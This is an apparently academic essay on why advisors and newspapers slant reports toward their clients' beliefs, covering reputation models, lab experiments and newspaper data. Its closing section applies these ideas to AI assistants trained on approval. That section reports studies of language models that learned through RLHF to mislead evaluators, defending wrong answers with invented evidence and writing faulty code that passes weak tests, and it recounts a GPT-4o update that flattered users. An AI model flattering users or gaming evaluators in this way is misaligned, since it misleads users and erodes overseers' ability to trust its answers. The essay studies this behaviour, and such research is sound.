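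### Evidence from readers, forecasters and analysts

People do judge sources by their conclusions, as the model requires. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose subjects found studies of the death penalty more convincing and better done when the results supported their own views. In a 2002 survey, nearly 30 percent of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15 percent of liberals. More than 35 percent of liberals believed National Public Radio to the same degree, compared with fewer than 20 percent of conservatives. These findings do not show that the judgements were rational, because people who liked hearing their own side would give similar answers. Gentzkow and Shapiro claim only that the experiments fit their model equally well.

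Gentzkow and Shapiro's first example of later feedback is weather forecasting. A forecaster who predicts snow in New Mexico in July will surprise her audience, but by the next day everyone knows whether she was right. Studies of American forecasters found little bias. When forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained about 20 percent of the time. But people also use weather forecasts to make practical decisions, which could make them want accuracy more than agreement.

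Sport is a better test, because fans care a lot about results that have few practical consequences for them. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the *New York Times* sports editor's predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds. The editor picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often, so he did not favour local teams in general. Six experts in the *Boston Globe* did slightly favour the local New England Patriots in an earlier period, though the Patriots were not their favourite team. These results are evidence against the writers having a strong wish to please local fans. They are weaker evidence that feedback limited the bias, since nobody observed the same writers making predictions that readers could not check.

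Some share analysts' forecasts are easier for investors to judge than others. Analysts' earnings forecasts are more optimistic for small companies and for companies with volatile earnings, where investors have more trouble telling a biased forecast from bad luck. Several studies also found that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches. Terence Lim, who documented the first pattern, attributed it instead to analysts trying to please the companies to get access to private information, which would make the bias supply-driven. The second pattern may also have another explanation, because analysts know more as the announcement approaches. And optimism counts as conformity only if investors were already optimistic.

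Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a direct test has to compare what experts report with what they privately know, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### A test with nested balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem by giving the experts their information. In their main game, 94 people in Milan played as reporters or evaluators. A computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The reporter could see the ball's coloured shell, but its core, which stood for the truth, was hidden. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn and were unrelated in the uninformative one. Neither player knew which urn was used, so reporters did not know their own "ability".

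The reporter gave the evaluator a shell colour. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but those who saw an orange shell could report either colour. The evaluator then always saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Evaluators earned money for accurate estimates, and the reporter's pay rose with the evaluator's estimate.

The researchers varied the prior by making either six or eight of the ten cores in each urn blue. Across the two urns, the shell matched the core's colour three times in four, for blue and orange cores alike, which was also the accuracy of the consultant's surveys in the first section. With six blue cores, a reporter who saw an orange shell should have thought an orange core 67 percent likely, and honesty could be an equilibrium. With eight, a reporter who saw orange should still have thought a blue core 57 percent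 likely, and only misreporting could be an equilibrium.

After some practice, reporters chose to be honest 49 percent of the time with six blue cores and 37 percent of the time with eight. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but only 15 percent of reporters changed their behavior with the prior as predicted. About 41 percent mostly misreported under both priors, and 30 percent were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying.

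The widespread misreporting with six blue cores is harder to explain, since honesty earned slightly more there. One possible reason is that honesty pays only if evaluators expect it. To test this, Meloso and colleagues had 47 other people report to a computer that always treated reports as honest. Honesty rose by 17 percentage points with six blue cores but did not change significantly with eight, where lying to a trusting evaluator still earned more. Another 48 participants reported to a computer that started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. They behaved much as reporters had with human evaluators.

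With eight blue cores, the human evaluators gave a reporter who said "blue" and turned out to be wrong a 30 percent chance of having had the informative urn. The correct figure, given how often reporters lied, was 44 percent. The evaluators seem to have taken inaccuracy as a sign of dishonesty. Their mistake partly protected them because it reduced the profit from misreporting, though it didn't eliminate it.

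The experiment is good evidence that the reputational motive alone can lead people to misreport. The prior was the known mix of balls, so evaluators had no personal opinion for reporters to flatter, and nobody paid for agreement. Reporters still often claimed to have seen the expected colour when they had seen the unexpected one. The 30 percent who stayed honest when lying was to their advantage also suggest that the models, which assume advisors have no scruples, overstate how willing people are to lie.

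### Advisors who contradict the client

A contrary report can also make an advisor look competent. Suppose that strong consultants are right 90 percent of the time and weak ones 75 percent, that half of all consultants are strong, and that each knows his own type. The owner is again 80 percent sure of success. After an unfavourable survey, a strong consultant thinks failure 69 percent likely, while a weak one still thinks success 57 percent likely. If both types gave their honest opinions, only strong consultants would ever predict failure. Predicting failure would then show that a consultant was strong, even if the branch later succeeded, so weak consultants would want to predict it too.

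Ottaviani and Sørensen describe this equilibrium in their extension to experts who know their own ability. Strong consultants report honestly, and weak ones with unfavourable surveys sometimes predict failure. With the numbers above and an outcome that always becomes known, these weak consultants predict failure about 93 percent of the time, even though they believe the branch would probably succeed. They do not always predict failure because, if they did, a wrong prediction of failure would count heavily against them, since strong consultants make that mistake less often.

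The same thing can happen with figures. If the prior expectation is 1,000 and a survey gives 1,400, a consultant who trusts his survey might estimate 1,300, while one who doubts it might estimate 1,100. If the owner believes consultants give their honest best estimates, a figure far from her own suggests ability, which gives consultants a reason to exaggerate.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who invests repeatedly and wants to look like a fast learner. Unlike in the restaurant example, the market never observes whether his information was correct. At first he exaggerates his information. Later he becomes too reluctant to change course, because a change would suggest that he had been wrong. Levy (2004), in *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation*, finds that decision makers who know their own ability contradict public information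 too often, and that some refuse free advice to appear not to need it.

Contradicting a client raises an advisor's reputation if she thinks able advisors do it more often than weak ones, and lowers it if she thinks the opposite. Suppose she believes a project has an 80 percent chance of success. She should then expect consultants who are always right to predict failure 20 percent of the time. Consultants who are right 75 percent of the time would predict it 35 percent of the time if they passed on their survey results, but never if they gave their own opinions. A contrary survey result should therefore lower her opinion of a consultant, while a contrary judgement should raise it, even when the same consultant could have offered either.

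Advisors who do not know their own ability cannot use boldness to signal it, which favours conformity. Those who do know it may conform or be bold, as the newspaper and the bold consultant show. Later feedback restrains conformity only if the advisor's evidence is strong enough to change his own mind. Conformity also depends on how the client rewards reputation. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that a judge choosing between two advisors can keep the informed one honest by favouring the more extreme report when both look plausible.

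### When the client doubts the advisor's motives

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers a client who doubts her advisor's motives but not his ability. The advisor wants her to decide well, but she suspects that he may favour one decision regardless of the evidence. He wants her to trust him so that she will listen to him in future.

Suppose one restaurant consultant in four secretly takes a commission from the landlord and always recommends the branch. The others recommend it only after a favourable survey, which they get 65 percent of the time. If the owner expects this behaviour, a recommendation raises the probability that her consultant is on commission from 25 to 34 percent, and advice against the branch lowers it to zero. An impartial consultant with a favourable survey may therefore advise against a branch he believes in. Morris shows that an impartial consultant who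 cares enough about his future influence will convey no information today.

The direction of this distortion depends on the bias the client suspects. The consultant contradicts the optimistic owner when the survey does not justify it. If she had expected the branch to fail and still suspected consultants of working for the landlord, the same wish to look impartial would have led him to agree with her.

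## Clients who like to be confirmed

The restaurant owner in the last section wanted accurate advice, and she rewarded agreement because she took it as a sign of competence. A simpler explanation is that she enjoys hearing that she is right. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2004) models newspapers whose readers have this taste for confirmation. They prefer reports that match their beliefs, even when those reports are no more accurate.

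### Readers who dislike both slant and bad news

A newspaper receives data, d, on something that interests its readers, such as the state of the economy. It reports n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who believes that the figure is b, and who pays a price P for the paper, gets satisfaction of

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all, χ measures how much she dislikes slant, and φ measures how much she dislikes news that is far from her belief. She dislikes slant because it makes her spend time and effort working out what really happened.

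The slant may come entirely from the choice of facts, as it did in the reports from Samarra. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two newspapers reporting the same rise in unemployment, from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one under the headline "Recession fears grow" and the other under "Turnaround in sight".

Suppose that a single newspaper serves readers who all hold the same belief. It can charge them whatever the paper is worth to them, so it earns most by choosing the slant that satisfies them most. For any data d, it has to make the sum of the two penalties, χs² + φ(d + s − b)², as small as possible. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

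2χs + 2φ(d + s − b) = 0

s = [φ / (χ + φ)] × (b − d)

The newspaper therefore moves its report from the evidence towards its readers' belief by a fixed fraction of the distance between them. The fraction is larger when readers care more about agreement and smaller when they dislike slant more. If readers don't care about agreement at all (φ is zero), the newspaper reports honestly. A rival with the same readers would slant just as much, so competition would lower only the price.

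The formula also applies to a consultant. Suppose the owner expects a second branch to draw 1,300 customers a week and the survey indicates 1,000. If customers are measured in hundreds, χ is 2 and φ is 1, then the fraction is 1/3 and the consultant reports 1,100.

| Report | Penalty for slant | Penalty for disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (honest) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
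| 1,200 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,300 (full agreement) | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The owner would be as happy with a figure of 1,200 as with the honest one, but much less happy if the consultant just repeated her opinion, which would serve her badly even by her own standards.

In this model, readers know the newspaper's rule for slanting before they buy. An owner who knows that her consultant moves every figure a third of the way towards her own can work back from 1,100 to 1,000. She loses no information, whereas the clients in the last two sections could not recover what their advisors had left out. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that sophisticated readers can undo a predictable distortion, but those who take the report at face value will still be misled. Mullainathan and Shleifer's reader also enjoys seeing 1,100 more than 1,000, even if she could work out that the 1,100 stands for 1,000.

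Slant also affects readers whose beliefs are right on average, because they too dislike changing their minds. Even if the owner's expectations are neither too high nor too low on average, her consultant will shrink every surprise, good or bad, by a third.

### Taste and inference

An owner who treats agreement as a sign of ability will rehire a consultant who agreed with her, and so will an owner who simply enjoys agreement. An observer who sees only whom they hire cannot tell which motive each owner has. To find out, the observer has to change something that affects the two owners differently.

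Suppose the owner has seen the consultant's results from hundreds of earlier surveys and knows exactly how accurate he is. If she valued agreement only as a clue to his ability, she has nothing left to learn from it, so he gains nothing by slanting his report. But if she enjoys agreement for its own sake, he still has a reason to slant the report, because knowing his accuracy doesn't reduce her enjoyment.

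Later feedback should also affect the two owners differently. In the last section, weak consultants stayed honest when the truth was likely enough to emerge. Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula has no term for feedback, because the reader gets her satisfaction when she reads the report. Feedback could still reduce the slant if the reader, once disappointed, came to dislike slant more, which would raise χ, but the model does not require this.

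Higher stakes, by contrast, should reduce slant that comes from taste, because accuracy becomes more valuable while the pleasure of agreement stays the same. Gentzkow and colleagues give a condition for when the pleasure outweighs the lost information. Suppose that the owner is 60 percent sure of success, that surveys are right 75 percent of the time, and that she follows the consultant's advice. She can then expect to make the right decision 75 percent of the time with an honest consultant, and 60 percent of the time with one who always predicts success. If the right decision is worth $10,000 more to her than the wrong one, constant agreement costs her $1,500 on average. If it is worth $100,000 more, the cost is $15,000, and fewer owners would give up that much for the same pleasure.

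In the reputation model, by contrast, the value of the decision does not affect how often weak consultants misreport. Higher stakes would reduce misreporting only indirectly, for instance if they led the owner to check the facts before rehiring.

A client who is very sure of her belief can indulge her taste for confirmation without making a worse decision. Suppose an owner is 80 percent sure that the branch would succeed, and would lose as much by opening a branch that fails as by passing up one that would succeed. She would open it whatever the survey found, so hearing only pleasant advice wouldn't change her decision.

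Gentzkow and colleagues describe another reason for preferring like-minded sources, which they call delegation. A busy client may want only a verdict. An owner who is optimistic for good reasons should give up the branch only if the evidence against it is strong, so she will do best with a consultant who says "no" only in such cases. If a consultant said "no" whenever the evidence was slightly unfavourable, she would have to ignore the advice. Delegation explains why a rational client might choose a like-minded summary even when she knows exactly how her source selects its facts, but not why she would want one that misstates the evidence.

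### Demand for a slanted newsletter

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tried to separate people's desire for confirmation from their desire for accuracy by showing them how a newspaper had used a source. In November 2021 they recruited about 2,700 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They told these voters that the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress nonpartisan estimates, had studied a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage. The office expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs.

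The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. The researchers told a random half of the participants about the one-sided article and the other half about the balanced one, without using words such as "bias". They then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy. Only about 3 percent of participants had read the newspaper in the previous year, so most had no firm opinion of it.

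A second experiment, with about 2,300 other voters, reversed the slant. It concerned a Republican healthcare plan that would reduce the deficit by over $100 billion and leave over 20 million more people uninsured. The one-sided article mentioned only the uninsured.

The table compares people who learned of one-sided coverage with those who learned of balanced coverage. Changes in perceived accuracy are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

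| Voters and direction of slant | Change in perceived accuracy | Sign-ups with balanced coverage | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, slanted right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden voters, slanted left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points |
| Trump voters, slanted left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump voters, slanted right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points |

Sign-ups fell clearly only when the slant went against the voters' own side. When the slant favoured their side, neither of the two changes in sign-ups was statistically distinguishable from zero. If voters had cared only about confirmation, both changes should have been increases, so accuracy seems to have mattered too.

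The best evidence of a taste for confirmation comes from Biden voters. They thought left-slanted coverage made the newsletter much less accurate, yet were nearly as willing to subscribe. If their demand had depended only on perceived accuracy, and had responded to it as strongly as it did for right-slanted coverage, sign-ups would have fallen by about 7 points. They fell by 2.6 points (95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.2).

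The results for Trump voters are less informative. They thought right-slanted coverage made the newsletter only slightly less accurate, so a reader who cared only about accuracy might also have been almost as willing to subscribe. The fall in their demand for left-slanted news is also less certain. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level with controls for participants' characteristics (p = 0.033) but not without them (p = 0.093).

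Chopra and colleagues then estimated how much weight readers gave to each motive. In their model, the newsletter's appeal depends on how accurate a reader thinks it is and how far it seems to lean toward her views. Readers gave accuracy 41 percent of the weight and confirmation 59 percent, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal weights. Among Biden voters without a college degree, confirmation accounted for almost all of the demand, while those with a degree weighted the two motives more equally.

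Delegation is an unlikely explanation for these results. When the researchers asked a separate group why the *Herald* had reported only one figure, 54 percent mentioned political bias, and very few suggested that the newspaper was choosing facts on its readers' behalf. However, people may not recognise or admit all their motives. Participants also rated the newsletter's accuracy after deciding whether to subscribe, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice. The stakes were also low, since few people base important decisions on a free newsletter about economic policy. If the argument about stakes is right, confirmation should matter less to clients when they have more to lose.

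### When welcome news seems more accurate

Trump voters may have reacted mildly to the missing poverty figure because they had honest reasons to doubt it, and so lost little by not seeing it. Or they may have wanted the figure to be wrong and let that wish distort their judgment of it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) gave participants messages from which a rational person could infer nothing about whether the source was truthful. Participants first answered factual questions by choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate before Barack Obama became president and asked for the rate at the end of his presidency. Participants then received a message that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came either from a source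 that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one.

Because a participant thinks both directions are equally likely, she should expect the truthful source and the lying source each to say "greater" half the time. She therefore can't learn anything about the source from either message. Any difference in her trust must come from something other than rational inference from her prior.

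Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main parties. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful if it suited their party. The difference appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. On these topics, participants trusted the lying source's messages 6 points more than the truthful source's. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they favoured, and the lying source's messages placed the answer even further in that direction.

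Thaler's experiment measures trust. When he asked some participants what they would pay for a message, they valued messages on political and neutral topics about equally, so there was no sign that they wanted the political ones more. But the result makes taste and inference harder to tell apart, because clients who sincerely try to judge accuracy may still favour the advisor who tells them what they want to hear. Since these clients are mistaken about the source, a reliable record of its past accuracy should weaken their favouritism, though it would not change a plain taste for agreement.

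### Advisors who expect wishful clients

Whether this bias leads to slant depends on whether advisors notice it. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) tested this with 750 American social media users, half of them senders and half receivers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Each receiver first said how likely she thought each answer was. The sender learned the correct answer and decided whether to send a true or a false message. He made this choice separately for every probability the receiver might have given. Sometimes he also knew which party she supported. The receiver then rated the chance that his message was true.

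Some senders earned more if receivers rated their messages as likely to be true, while others were paid the same regardless of the ratings. The rules didn't make lying necessary, since an honest sender would have earned the highest possible rating if receivers had trusted every message. Paying for high ratings still raised the rate of false messages on political questions by 7.3 percentage points, from about 21 percent. The share of senders who never sent a false message fell from 43 to 21 percent.

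Because senders chose a message for each possible prior, Thaler could separate what receivers believed from what they presumably wanted to believe. For a given prior, senders working for high ratings sent false messages 7.1 points more often when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true answer did. The receiver's party had no measurable effect on the other senders, which suggests that they had no wish to please receivers for its own sake.

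The receiver's prior had a larger effect. Senders who wanted high ratings were 25 percentage points more likely to send a false message to a receiver who was certain of the wrong answer than to one who was certain of the right answer. These senders conformed to the receiver's prior, as the models in the last two sections predict, and also slanted their messages towards her politics.

Receivers knew how senders were paid and had practised the sender's role themselves. They still rated messages from senders who had a reason to please them as highly as messages from other senders. The rational clients in the earlier models would have expected distortion from those senders and discounted their messages.

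Senders overestimated how much receivers favored welcome messages. They expected undecided receivers to rate welcome messages 30 points higher than unwelcome ones. Across all priors, receivers facing senders who wanted high ratings rated welcome messages only about 11 points higher, and part of this gap reflected what the receivers already believed. An advisor who overestimates his clients' bias can therefore end up telling falsehoods to clients who would have accepted the truth.

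Senders might also have favoured the receiver's party because, as in Morris's model, they thought receivers would suspect them of bias against that party and so distrust unwelcome messages. To rule this out, Thaler ran another experiment with 500 senders and 50 receivers. Receivers judged pairs of messages from a computer, one true and one false, about whether the answer was above or below their own best guess. Senders only bet on which message a receiver would believe, so their motives could not affect the receiver's judgement. Senders who earned money for correct bets chose the false message 14.5 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the true one did. On political questions, between 56 and 63 percent of senders gave up a little of their potential earnings to learn the receiver's party.

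In one variation of the main experiment, senders earned more if receivers judged them more truthful than another sender over the whole experiment. This reward did not significantly increase lying, and the receiver's party had less influence on what senders reported. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that it matters whether clients grade each report separately or the advisor's whole record.

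### American newspapers and their readers

Newspapers have more to gain from pleasing their audience than participants in an online experiment do, and they can study that audience for years. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how closely American daily newspapers follow the politics of the people in their area.

Gentzkow and Shapiro began with speeches in Congress in 2005 and looked for two- and three-word phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans called the tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers then counted such phrases in the news coverage of 433 newspapers, leaving out opinion pieces where they could. A newspaper whose language resembled that of Republican members of Congress counted as slanted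 to the right. The index compares newspapers with one another and does not define a score for unbiased reporting.

Computer counts of this kind can go wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that score came from one phrase, "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more often than Republicans did. But the index agreed with readers' opinions of a paper's politics for the large newspapers where Gentzkow and Shapiro had those opinions.

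Within the same local market, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in postal districts with more Republicans, whom the researchers identified from political donations. From these sales, they estimated the slant that would have earned each newspaper the most money. On average, the actual slant was close to it. Readers' politics accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity accounted for about 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and owners' political donations did not predict slant.

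Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but is unlikely to depend on the local paper. Newspapers in more religious areas leaned right, as we would expect if they followed their readers.

This is good evidence that slant in American newspapers came more from readers' demand than from owners' opinions, but it doesn't show why readers wanted like-minded papers. Gentzkow and Shapiro assumed only that people prefer a newspaper that matches their politics, which would be true whether they enjoyed agreement or took it as a sign of quality.

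An earlier version of *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2022) raised a further doubt about measures based on wording. It isn't obvious that "estate tax" conveys more information than "death tax", so readers who prefer one phrase may not be giving up any accuracy. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, such wording may carry almost no penalty for slant. A newspaper could then adopt all of its readers' vocabulary and still lose them if it left out a figure they needed.

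## What carries over to models trained on approval

Suppose the restaurant owner takes her unfavourable survey to an AI assistant and tells it she is sure that a second branch would make money. The assistant earns no fee and has no contract to lose. The economic models could still predict its answer if four premises hold:

1. The training reward follows a person's judgement of the answer.
2. That person has a prior and can check the answer only in part.
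3. The assistant can detect the prior.
4. Training moves the assistant towards whatever earns reward.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers reward more than approval. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or code that has to pass tests, the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion. The first premise is therefore most plausible for advice and predictions, such as an answer to the owner's question.

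Developers also use language models to grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. This removes the human rater but can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". For each value, they trained one copy of a small model on the rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite. They then measured how often the models failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. After 10 training steps, the two groups differed by 0.3 percentage points. After 1,000 steps, the rates were 39.9 and 36.9 percent. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to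 produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### What raters believe and what they can check

Raters rarely have time to verify every answer, so they may fall back on their own opinions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, and gave ten computing students ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators judged answers from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

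| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. They had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. These models were small by current standards, but the experiment is good evidence that answers can gain approval without becoming more correct when people can only partly check them. It does not show that models conform to evaluators' prior beliefs, because the evaluators had no particular opinion about the passages.

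Some raters may have no stable opinion for a model to conform to. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give ratings without holding a view, or make one up on the spot. When they excluded the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it could slant training, whereas random noise would only make training less efficient. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that this could happen because raters are usually paid annotators in managed workplaces, where shared working conditions can push many of them towards the same choices. Training could then pick up a shared bias that reflects nobody's beliefs about the question.

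### How an assistant detects a belief

The owner stated her belief outright. Other users can reveal theirs through earlier conversations or through how they phrase a question, such as by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. Two models then explained policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's conversation history, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views.

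History alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer her politics, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Students judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45 percent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues got a similar result with invented users. They tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile before a message designed to invite agreement. When the profile described the message's supposed author, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the increase did not come merely from adding a profile.

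These experiments show that assistants can detect a user's beliefs. In training, however, the reward often depends on a rater, whose beliefs may differ from the user's and do not appear in the prompt.

### Rater, user and customer

The restaurant consultant had one client, who held the belief, judged the report and decided whether to hire him again. With an AI assistant, three different people can fill these roles.

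A rater compares a few answers to one prompt and then doesn't interact with the assistant again. She most resembles Prendergast's supervisor, who grades a report against her own opinion because she has little other information. The assistant cannot see what an individual rater thinks, and Hanson thought a boss should keep her opinions hidden from her advisors in the same way. But a reward model fitted to the choices of many raters captures what they tend to believe, so training can still favour common misconceptions.

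A rater may also prefer an answer that agrees with the prompt even if she does not share the belief it expresses, because agreement seems more supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since she then has her own belief to defend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of ratings that differ in the rater's relation to the prompt. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. The preferred answers were slightly more agreeable in all three sets, but the prompts and answers differ too much between sets for the comparison to settle the conjecture.

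A user who clicks thumbs-up does hold the belief the assistant conforms to, and she reacts before she can learn whether the answer was right. Mullainathan and Shleifer's reader, who enjoys agreement as she reads, is a good model for her. She may also believe agreement is a sign of quality, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* trusted agreeable models more.

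In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after starting the release. The company believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

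The customer decides which assistant to keep using or paying for. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model fits her best, because she judges the assistant on many answers, and later events may have shown whether some of them were right. Here the company is the advisor with a reputation to protect, and it can introduce slant by choosing which version of a model to release. Before OpenAI's April update, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

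### Conformity without a motive

The consultant shaded his report because he expected the owner to judge him by it. An assistant need not have any such expectation, and a language model has no career, though a company may have one. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to the word "sycophancy" partly for this reason, since it historically implied calculated insincerity for personal gain. They prefer "agreeableness bias" when researchers have not measured how people perceive the behaviour.

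Selection can make the answers a user sees conform to her beliefs without changing the model or requiring it to have a motive to please her. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Suppose 30 percent of the model's answers agree with the user, the rest correct her, and agreeing answers always score slightly higher. With four draws, she sees a correction only if all four answers correct her, so she sees agreement with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

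Training on the same scores changes the model itself by making high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. They start from the quantity in the first section, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means stronger optimisation.

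Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Their Theorem 1 is

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance, Cov, and the average on the right are both taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers that agree tend to have larger values of e^(βr). Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreement and e^(βr) are positively correlated before training. The theorem also holds for any other behaviour that g can measure on a bounded scale.

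Theorem 2 gives a simpler test for weak optimisation. If the covariance between g and the reward r itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, then training with any positive β up to some threshold β₀ > 0 increases the behaviour. For a single prompt, the covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose every answer that agrees with the owner gets exactly one point more reward than every correction. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training raises the odds to 1.16, so the model then agrees about 54 percent of the time. A model that agreed 1 percent of the time ends up at about 2.7 percent.

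| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident in its knowledge. The middle column supports this, but confidence offers much less protection under strong optimisation (last column), and only a model that never agreed would be completely safe.

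Stronger optimisation can also reverse the effect if rewards vary within a group. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 percent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5 percent, which are excellent, score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, so weak optimisation increases agreement. At β = 2, the average weight is 7.4 for agreeing answers and 21.1 for corrections, with almost all of the latter coming from the excellent corrections, so training reduces agreement.

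### From raters' choices to rewards

The reward gap has to come from the ratings. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by taking every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and finding the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing one. The bias is

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

with the pairs weighted by how often the starting model produces them. Their Theorem 4 covers ratings that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with unlimited data. Agreeing answers then have the higher average reward if and only if B is positive. Theorem 5 allows for an imperfect fit. If ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, a B greater than ε / [δ(1 − δ)] is enough to guarantee the gap.

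Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the servile answers lose so heavily that they bring B down to about −0.09, so agreement has the lower average reward. Counting how often raters choose agreement therefore doesn't fully predict what training will do.

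Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

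A further test of the prediction used best-of-N sampling from a different model. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

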